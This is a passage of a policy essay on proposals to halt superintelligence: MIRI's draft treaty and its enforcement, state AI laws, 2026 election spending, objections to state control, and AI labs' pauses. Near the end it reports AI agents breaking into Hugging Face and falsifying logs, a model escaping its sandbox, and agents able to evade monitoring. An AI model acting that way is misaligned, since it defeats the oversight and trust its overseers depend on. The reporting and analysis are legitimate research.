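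| H100 chips in one cluster | How easily could authorities find it? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need to register it | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Hard, and harder still below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 4 months |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks, but it would need more than three years to complete a training run of the size that Biden wanted companies to report. That delay protects people only if algorithms stop improving. A hidden stock of this size is plausible, since Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

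Under the draft, somebody could break the limit on retraining existing models without owning enough chips to attract an inspection, because sixteen unregistered chips could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues accepted that the threshold might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. At the data centre they could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which make it hard to train a model but still allow people to use one. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

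The inspectors might have less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres. Governments would probably insist on this limit, but military sites are where they would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on computation. The restrictions cover more powerful or efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease.

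Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 researchers between them, few enough for governments to follow many of them.

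The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a new approach to AI without needing a building that a satellite could see. Scher and colleagues admitted that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates the right to free speech.

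### Inspections, sanctions and airstrikes

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved it by consensus, the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because each would join mainly to make sure that the other had stopped.

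The draft tries to compensate with other sources of information. The two countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the Technical Body learned. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. A whistleblower is probably the best hope of exposing a small secret project, though asylum does little for someone who can't leave the country.

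The response to a violation would usually start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build a superintelligence could sabotage the project or bomb its data centre. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would also apply to countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues listed precedents including the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025.

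China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, so it is much harder to believe that the United States would bomb a data centre there, or that China would regard the attack as permitted by a treaty. The threat could work against smaller countries, but between the two founders, the United States and China, the agreement relies on both believing that a superintelligence would kill them too.

A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would be unlikely to do that willingly. Scher and colleagues cited North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning, and suggested that the United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips. They left the switches out of the draft because they wanted to keep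 it to the minimum needed for deterrence.

### Does this still depend on competent officials?

Hibbard's 2003 proposal had many of the same parts. Reaching his computing threshold would have taken about a million chips then, and now takes roughly one H100. But the most capable models have grown faster than chips have improved, and training one takes thousands of H100s. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory they use. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected AI to come within reach of a lone hacker. For now, developers need large data centres and equipment from a few suppliers, which makes enforcement much easier to imagine. His old fear is still the draft's reason for restricting research.

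MIRI still doesn't think officials understand AI. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators", Scher and colleagues wrote. In 2003 Yudkowsky thought the best researchers knew better than officials. MIRI now thinks the researchers don't know either, so it asks officials to stop the researchers rather than tell them how to build a safe machine. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity without knowing anything about a machine's goals.

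The drafters also assumed that the two rival governments would suspect each other of hiding chips, so they did not rely on voluntary declarations. In a separate post, Abecassis, one of the drafters, compared the agreement to a military alliance and gave examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison is helpful only if both governments recognise the threat. They would have to take the danger of a superintelligence partly on trust, whereas countries can usually see an invading army.

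This answers the old doubt about competence for the main ban, but other parts of the draft still depend on officials' judgment. They could pause an approved training run if they saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". They would also decide which methods belong on the approved list and which research is too dangerous to allow. The head of the Technical Body could permit runs above 10^24 operations for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, if the head judged them safe and neither council member objected. Eventually somebody would have to decide whether alignment researchers had succeeded and the halt could end.

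If officials are too cautious in these decisions, people lose some useful technology. The exemptions are more worrying, because a mistake there could allow what the treaty is meant to prevent. Companies would also lobby hard for them, as public choice economists would expect. Governments could avoid much of this problem by dropping the exemptions, but they would then give up benefits that might persuade voters to accept the treaty.

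### Meetings with legislators

Members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI answered that they were not policy experts and did not expect the treaty to pass soon. They said much less about easier measures that might lead up to it. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of their book in Congress.

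This sort of interest changed the mind of at least one other sceptic, who wrote the LessWrong post *today might be my last birthday*. They had paid little attention to governments, thinking them not sane enough to intervene in the race. They now believed that some officials would listen to scientists, and that the United States and China could stop the race together because so few companies supply the chips.

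ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. In the article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti of ControlAI reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. These proposals show that some politicians will publicly support a ban, but they are weaker evidence that a government will adopt one, since few bills from individual British MPs become law without government support.

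### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The biggest fight over a more modest law took place in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have let the state sue a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Alexander and Mowshowitz both wrote in its favour, although Mowshowitz had wanted to abolish the FDA.

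OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to any rule based on computation, including MIRI's, though MIRI's limit is much lower, so fewer dangerous models would fall below it.

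A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the state legislator Alex Bores wrote.

Under transparency laws, officials mainly have to check that a company has published a plan and is following it. The company decides whether the plan is good enough. A younger Yudkowsky might have approved of this limited role for officials, but a company could obey both laws while building a superintelligence. Supporters can reply that the published plans and incident reports would help persuade people that stronger laws are necessary.

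### Money in the 2026 elections

Bores and Wiener, who wrote these state laws, then ran for Congress. In October 2025 the alignment researcher Eric Neyman urged LessWrong readers to donate to both. Federal law caps a person's donations to a candidate at $3,500 per election, so such appeals raise modest sums compared with what outside groups can spend.

Public First was the largest of these groups to favour regulation. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded it to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that its organisation Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First was not a rationalist organisation, although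 Anthropic had early rationalist funders.

Its main opponent was Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the November election results as they stood with two races undecided.

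| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It did help defeat Bores in a Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. But the victory also lost the group some support. After protests by OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million, and one of its best-known Democratic donors later distanced himself from it.

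Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, also won. That law mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems, so his victory is weak evidence that voters fear extinction.

It is hard to tell how many of these results the money changed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's count that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Democrats also did well across the country, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates who campaigned against data centres, not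 for a treaty. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, but according to HR NEWS, voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decided their votes.

The new members will also find it easier to block a law than to pass one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A formal treaty is harder still to pass, because the US Constitution requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

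## Why do some rationalists still oppose state control of AI?

Some rationalists are glad that such laws are hard to pass. They agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they expect state control to make it more dangerous. Officials might enforce the wrong rules, and anyone able to stop the whole world from building AI might have too much power. Some also worry about how political campaigning affects the people who take part in it.

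### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

After its 2023 letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute sent policy-makers a list of recommendations. According to *FLI report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute wanted outside audits, control of access to computing power, liability for harm, and "capable AI agencies at the national level". Critics doubted that governments could provide capable agencies. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a LessWrong post from the same year, criticized the FDA's record and predicted that companies would pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid a costly new certificate. The post compared this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as a version of an older plane before two of them crashed, killing 346 people.

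The LessWrong writer 1a3orn described an incompetent regulator in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), which consists of four very short stories. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team and fears that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The regulator objects that the model is worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or half-shaved heads. Alice has spent two months investigating her fear and found nothing, so her manager tells her to fix the regulator's problem or lose her job.

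In another story, a small group wants computing time for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The agency refuses but approves huge training runs by large AI companies and arms makers, whose requests fit its forms. One character explains that the agency has procedures instead of goals because a coalition with contradictory aims set it up. In a third, a frightened United States bans almost all AI work, researchers leave for countries such as India and Australia, and within four years AI has returned to its earlier level, in places where people care less about safety. In the last, a licensing law eliminates free models and leaves three corporations producing more than half of the country's manufactured goods.

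1a3orn did not expect all of this to happen, and some of the stories contradict each other. They illustrate public choice theory more than they add evidence for it. But 1a3orn also offered two real-world comparisons. Research ethics boards were meant to protect patients but often take up researchers' time with paperwork, and American environmental law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few similar renewable projects.

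A commenter on *AI regulation is unsafe* gave the usual reply, that regulation often goes wrong but a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster. This did not satisfy Ngo, who had seen little sign that supporters of regulation had thought about how companies might capture a regulator and make extinction more likely. He also distrusted the form of the argument, reasoning that if people who think everything is doomed are wrong, the world may have been on course to survive until they took some drastic step.

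Ngo's warning is sound for anyone planning a pivotal act, which a small group could carry out on its own mistaken judgment. It is a weaker argument against a law, because other people have to agree to it and can repeal it. But they would need time to notice the mistake, so people who expect a slow takeoff have more reason to tolerate flawed rules than people who expect a fast one.

### What happens when a pause ends?

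Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a halt could cause the sudden jump in AI ability that its supporters feared. Most proposals would stop companies from training larger models but let chip makers keep improving their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. Developers could use all of this added power, which Belrose called a hardware overhang, as soon as the pause ended, and researchers would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

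By the same formula, a six-month pause would add only about 15%. Better algorithms could matter more than better chips. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, it would fall ninefold during a two-year pause on training, about as much as Belrose expected from eight years of better chips. (The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers who can't run large experiments would make slower progress.)

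An overhang is therefore a serious problem for a pause that stops only large training runs and ends on a fixed date. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research and better chips, and it has no fixed end date. But a treaty can collapse, and its members would then race with whatever they had stockpiled.

Belrose also thought that, in practice, a pause would probably cover only some Western countries. The least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and those laboratories' progress would set a deadline for lifting the pause. During the pause, safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic suggested that a pause could be a stopgap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose answered that supporters could not assume those rules would follow, and had to ask whether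 a pause without them would be worse than no pause. MIRI did not want a purely Western pause either. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported a pause based on an agreement between countries and international companies.

A deeper disagreement was about alignment. Belrose thought companies had aligned GPT-4 fairly well by testing ideas on real models. She saw the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as an example of what a pause does to research, because alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theories that mostly failed. She also argued that engineers have an advantage over parents and teachers, since they can read and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network. In her view, if a model were secretly planning murder, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan would not help the model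 score well.

Commenters replied that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations, and that nobody could yet distinguish a model that would always behave well from one that would later turn against people. Someone who shares Belrose's optimism sees a pause as giving up useful research to avoid a small risk. But her complaint that researchers would be stuck with GPT-4 is weaker now, because a pause today would leave them with much more capable models.

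### Would stopping AI require too much power?

Belrose would have opposed even an effective worldwide pause, because she thought the global institutions needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Max More, the philosopher who led the extropians, raised a similar objection in an online debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More argued that preventing AI would require so much top-down control that the control itself would threaten human freedom. He also pointed to the people who will die of ageing while they wait for AI to cure it.

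Another speaker, the futurist Natasha Vita-More, asked what would happen if somebody broke an agreement. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which the United States and China agreed to stop, North Korea carried on, and the two powers bombed its data centres with conventional weapons. This is frightening, but it would require neither a world state nor surveillance of ordinary citizens. Sandberg thought treaties influence governments more than people realise, but he pointed out that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, whereas making a nuclear weapon still requires a large enrichment plant.

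Sandberg's point supports More's objection better than More's own reported arguments do. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, governments would have to lower MIRI's limit of 16 unregistered H100 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same ability out of reach. By then they would be policing single computers. MIRI wants to restrict research so that this never becomes necessary, but that means telling scientists what they may study and publish.

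The computer scientist Mark Miller thinks a ban would concentrate power in a different way. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he argued in a debate with Yudkowsky that a pause would increase the chance of a singleton, a single agent so powerful that nobody can challenge it. This could happen, for example, if honest developers stop while a secret project continues, so that nobody is close behind when it succeeds.

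Mark Miller wanted to keep power divided and preserve human institutions as AI develops. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists two technical examples from their discussion. One was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. The other was Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby data. Secure software might let people and AIs deal with each other without trust, but a proof about software assumes that the hardware works as expected, and an attack like Rowhammer can make that assumption false.

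Dividing power also works only if the most capable AIs stay roughly equal. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thought this was the more likely outcome because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is difficult to scale up, and competitors are only slightly ahead of one another. Even so, a balance between AIs might not protect humans. When speakers in the January debate discussed giving an AI many goals, Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people the same way as a machine with one such goal. A thousand separate machines without friendly goals could also treat people that way.

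Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed decentralised defence in a 2023 essay. He wanted people to speed up technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, that help defenders without putting anyone in charge. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that speakers in the January debate proposed a similar "technological immune system". These measures would be useful against a terrorist with a new virus, but they are less convincing against a superintelligence that can think of attacks the defenders have never considered.

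Buterin seems to have taken that problem seriously. In 2025 he suggested that large AI chips might need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could cut the world's computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency. The approval would cover every chip or none, so officials could not use it to favour one country or company. This proposal answers part of More's objection, since an authority that can only stop everyone at once has fewer ways to abuse its power. It also puts Buterin closer to MIRI than his enthusiasm for decentralisation might suggest.

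Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published a more specific warning about concentrated power in April 2025. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. A leader whose AI systems can do their jobs needs far fewer willing people. The researchers worried about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems secretly trained to be loyal to a particular person, and small groups that keep the most powerful AI for themselves. They wanted several independent bodies to share access and oversight.

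### The US government and Anthropic

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), a talk given before the 2024 election, Ngo associated the fear of concentrated power with Elon Musk and the Republicans, who he thought were campaigning for decentralisation and freedom. He thought it would probably be better if the Republicans won. By the time the text appeared, Musk was working for President Trump. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly support censoring criticism of himself or the administration. Ngo conceded that he should have separated the group's platform from its motives. He suggested it would be more accurate to say that people like Musk favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical.

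A much larger test came in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is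 Illegal*.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August a federal judge in California called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and that their assessment of the risk rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal power. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the restrictions it builds into Claude were enough to justify the label. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case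 Next?*, 2026).

The government also showed that it could take an advanced model out of use almost immediately. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The company complained in a statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work done in between as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is not what alignment researchers usually mean by the word.

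The military dispute is good evidence that fear of state power is justified. Officials were fighting for fewer limits on surveillance and weapons, two of the abilities that would be most useful in a coup. If the California judge was right, they also misunderstood the technology they were trying to control, so they could do harm despite their incompetence. But the June order contradicts the claim that governments cannot stop AI companies. Supporters of a ban could cite how quickly Anthropic complied, though opponents could object that the government had to explain so little.

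Some of the danger comes from officials deciding each case as they please. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a formal process for reviewing new models. A published rule that applies to every developer would be harder to use as a punishment, but only if courts were willing to enforce it against the government.

### A ban compared with a national project

In a national AI project, the government builds the most powerful AI itself or directs a company to do so, as Hibbard proposed in the strict version of his 2003 plan. A narrow ban forbids everyone, including governments, from developing more powerful general-purpose AI and leaves other uses alone. Many of the objections are much stronger against one policy than the other.

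| Objection | Narrow ban | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Officials choose bad safety rules | Weaker, because they mostly count chips, though they may grant exemptions | Strong, because they decide how to build the AI |
| Large companies benefit | Weak, if they have to stop too | Strong for the companies that get the contracts |
| Work moves abroad | Strong if one country acts alone, weaker if the United States and China act together | Rivals may start projects of their own |
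| AI jumps ahead when the controls end | Strong, unless research and chip development also stop | Weak, because development never stops |
| The enforcers gain too much power | They gain powers to inspect and punish | They also own the best AI |
| A leader uses AI in a coup | The ban delays the AI that the leader would need | Strong, because a few people control the AI |

An AI ban could turn into a state-run AI project. To enforce MIRI's draft treaty, governments would gather all large clusters of chips into places they can inspect. A government that then abandoned the treaty would know where to find the chips for its own project. Supporters of the ban therefore need some protection against its enforcers, such as foreign inspectors at every site or Buterin's rule that chips must all run or all stop.

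### Does campaigning damage the people who do it?

Ngo's talk was mainly about the AI safety movement's own competence. A start-up that fails goes bankrupt and does little further harm, but a movement that influences laws can do great harm while it is succeeding. He accused environmentalists of blocking nuclear power and slowing clean energy construction. He could imagine AI safety campaigners doing something similar, by restricting the open models that researchers study or by centralising control of AI in a way that makes a takeover easier. He expected almost everyone to start caring about AI safety as AI improved, but thought perhaps half of them would be making things worse without anyone knowing which half.

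Ngo also feared that the movement would split along party lines. People who worry that AI will let a few terrorists make a biological weapon tend to want central control, while people who worry about tyranny want control spread widely. He thought both groups had a point. He wanted laws with checks and balances like those of the US Constitution, instead of an agency that can simply approve or veto a model. He also wanted people to explore how governments could use AI themselves, for example to get a neutral opinion in a political conflict.

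Some of Ngo's evidence that bureaucracy does harm was poor. He noted that the American economy had grown much faster than Europe's and blamed this mostly on European regulation. A reader replied that the difference was almost entirely population growth. Between 2000 and 2022, America's economy grew by about 55% and its population by 20%, so output per person rose by 29%. The European Union's economy grew by about 35% and its population by 5%, so its output per person also rose by 29%. Another commenter objected that fossil fuel companies had caused climate change, however foolish the restrictions on nuclear power were.

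That commenter also disagreed with Ngo about cooperation. Ngo had argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that trying to control other people usually backfires, which leaves the person trying more worried and more eager for control. He preferred plans that work if the rest of the world cooperates. The commenter thought safety advocates should also prepare to win a struggle for power, because human survival might depend on restricting open models or centralising AI development.

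But the same commenter thought campaigners had partly polarised the issue by starting too early, before most people cared about AI. The commenter quoted a suggestion that the 2023 pause letter should have come out in spring 2026. The public might have been more frightened by then, but the companies would also have had three more years to make AI useful to voters and to spend money on elections. Even in 2023, polls showed more support for a pause than opposition.

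In *The Flood*, Leicht warned that large donations can provoke opponents and make the whole subject toxic if they reach only a few visible groups. He thought heavy spending by the AI industry had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He also complained that a handful of organisations with similar tactics dominated AI safety advocacy in Washington. A Transformer article also described the base as too narrow, but called for more campaigning that involved far more ordinary people. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office, and coverage of the protest that used an AI-generated image of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. One reviewer of Grace's essay had worried about alliances of this kind.

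1a3orn argued that anyone who proposes a policy without looking for its drawbacks, or who treats people who mention them as opponents, is probably producing something closer to propaganda than honest reasoning. Some campaigners do discuss drawbacks. For example, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay by a supporter of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has a section on the drawbacks of weaker laws. Supporters of a ban have more opportunities to argue dishonestly than supporters of a national project, because they have to persuade the public, while a president could start a national project after a few private meetings.

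## How well have the early doubts held up?

The early sceptics seldom gave dates or probabilities, but four predictions follow from what they wrote: governments would ignore the danger, any rules they did write would be unworkable, AI companies would not restrain themselves, and rival states would not talk to each other about restraint.

People in power can say that AI is dangerous, act on the danger voluntarily, or accept a duty that others can enforce. A sceptic would expect many statements, some voluntary action while it requires little sacrifice, and few enforceable duties. The table sorts the main measures since 2023 by the consequences of breaking them.

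| Measure | Kind | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Statement | None |
| Biden's order to report large training runs, 2023 | Enforceable duty | None now, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Enforceable duty | For developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
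| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Enforceable duty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Enforceable duty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Voluntary act | None, since each company decides when to resume |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | None in law |
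| US–China dialogue on AI, agreed in September 2026 | Agreement to talk | None |

### Did governments ignore the danger?

The European Union did not. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who disobey, and it can also order them to withdraw a model. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules are not the ones aimed at catastrophes.

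A milder prediction, that governments would do too little, too late, has held up better, especially in Washington. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress has not replaced it. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked for a slower pace. Eleven weeks later, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) described the result as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

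The closest thing so far to the warning shot Soares discussed in 2022 came in July 2026. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. So far Soares's pessimism about Congress looks right, as does the commenter's prediction that a warning shot would change AI companies instead. But nobody died in these incidents, and five months is a short time for a legislature to act. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

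That delay is itself worrying. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Yudkowsky's old argument against relying on parliaments assumed a takeoff lasting weeks, but Amodei considers them too slow even for a change that takes years.

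### Were the rules unworkable?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that Congress would write unworkable rules about how to design a safe mind. Neither Congress nor the lawmakers who passed the laws in the table have tried to regulate how a safe mind is designed, so his prediction remains untested. These laws mostly require plans and reports, which officials can check without understanding a machine's goals.

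But a workable rule can still fail to cover the danger. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and a developer that kept its best model for its own use outside Europe might escape most of the Act. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened during the company's own training and testing. The American government's order to Anthropic in June did reach unwanted models quickly, but it followed no published standard.

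Amodei now wants Congress to go much further. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements from his essay of 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI models can improve themselves, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases.

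A waiting period is fairly easy to write down but intrusive to enforce, since inspectors would have to monitor what a company's staff do all day with an unreleased model. Staff could also keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model is only slightly better at AI research, a 90-day wait would slow their work very little. The wait would matter most after a sudden jump in ability, when researchers would most need the time.

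David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a laboratory with one family of models can afford but a business with many small custom models cannot. This is the public choice economists' warning applied to an AI company. It has some force against audits but less against the waiting period, which would most burden the companies whose models are good enough to help build their successors. Congress could exempt small models from both the audits and the waiting period, though safety advocates reply that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

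### Did AI companies restrain themselves?

A recent change in Anthropic's policy counts against the hope that good intentions would survive competition. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when everyone's capabilities are public, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

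Then several companies did stop some of their work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

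Neither pause is an example of coordination. A company whose models are attacking outsiders has good reasons to stop, including lawsuits and embarrassed customers, even if it has no competitors. In the terms of Grace's simple game, OpenAI had learned that building was more dangerous to itself than it had thought. The pauses do weaken the crudest version of the doubt, in which a racing company never stops for anything, but they left OpenAI to judge when it was safe to start again. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems, found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

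Anthropic's voluntary delay in November is better evidence. Amodei said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would be extended if progress by January was too slow. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier, a time when a company might be especially unwilling to disappoint investors. Its share price was more than 8% higher on the day of the announcement, although many things affect a single day's trading. The delay was short, however, and it did not bind any other company.

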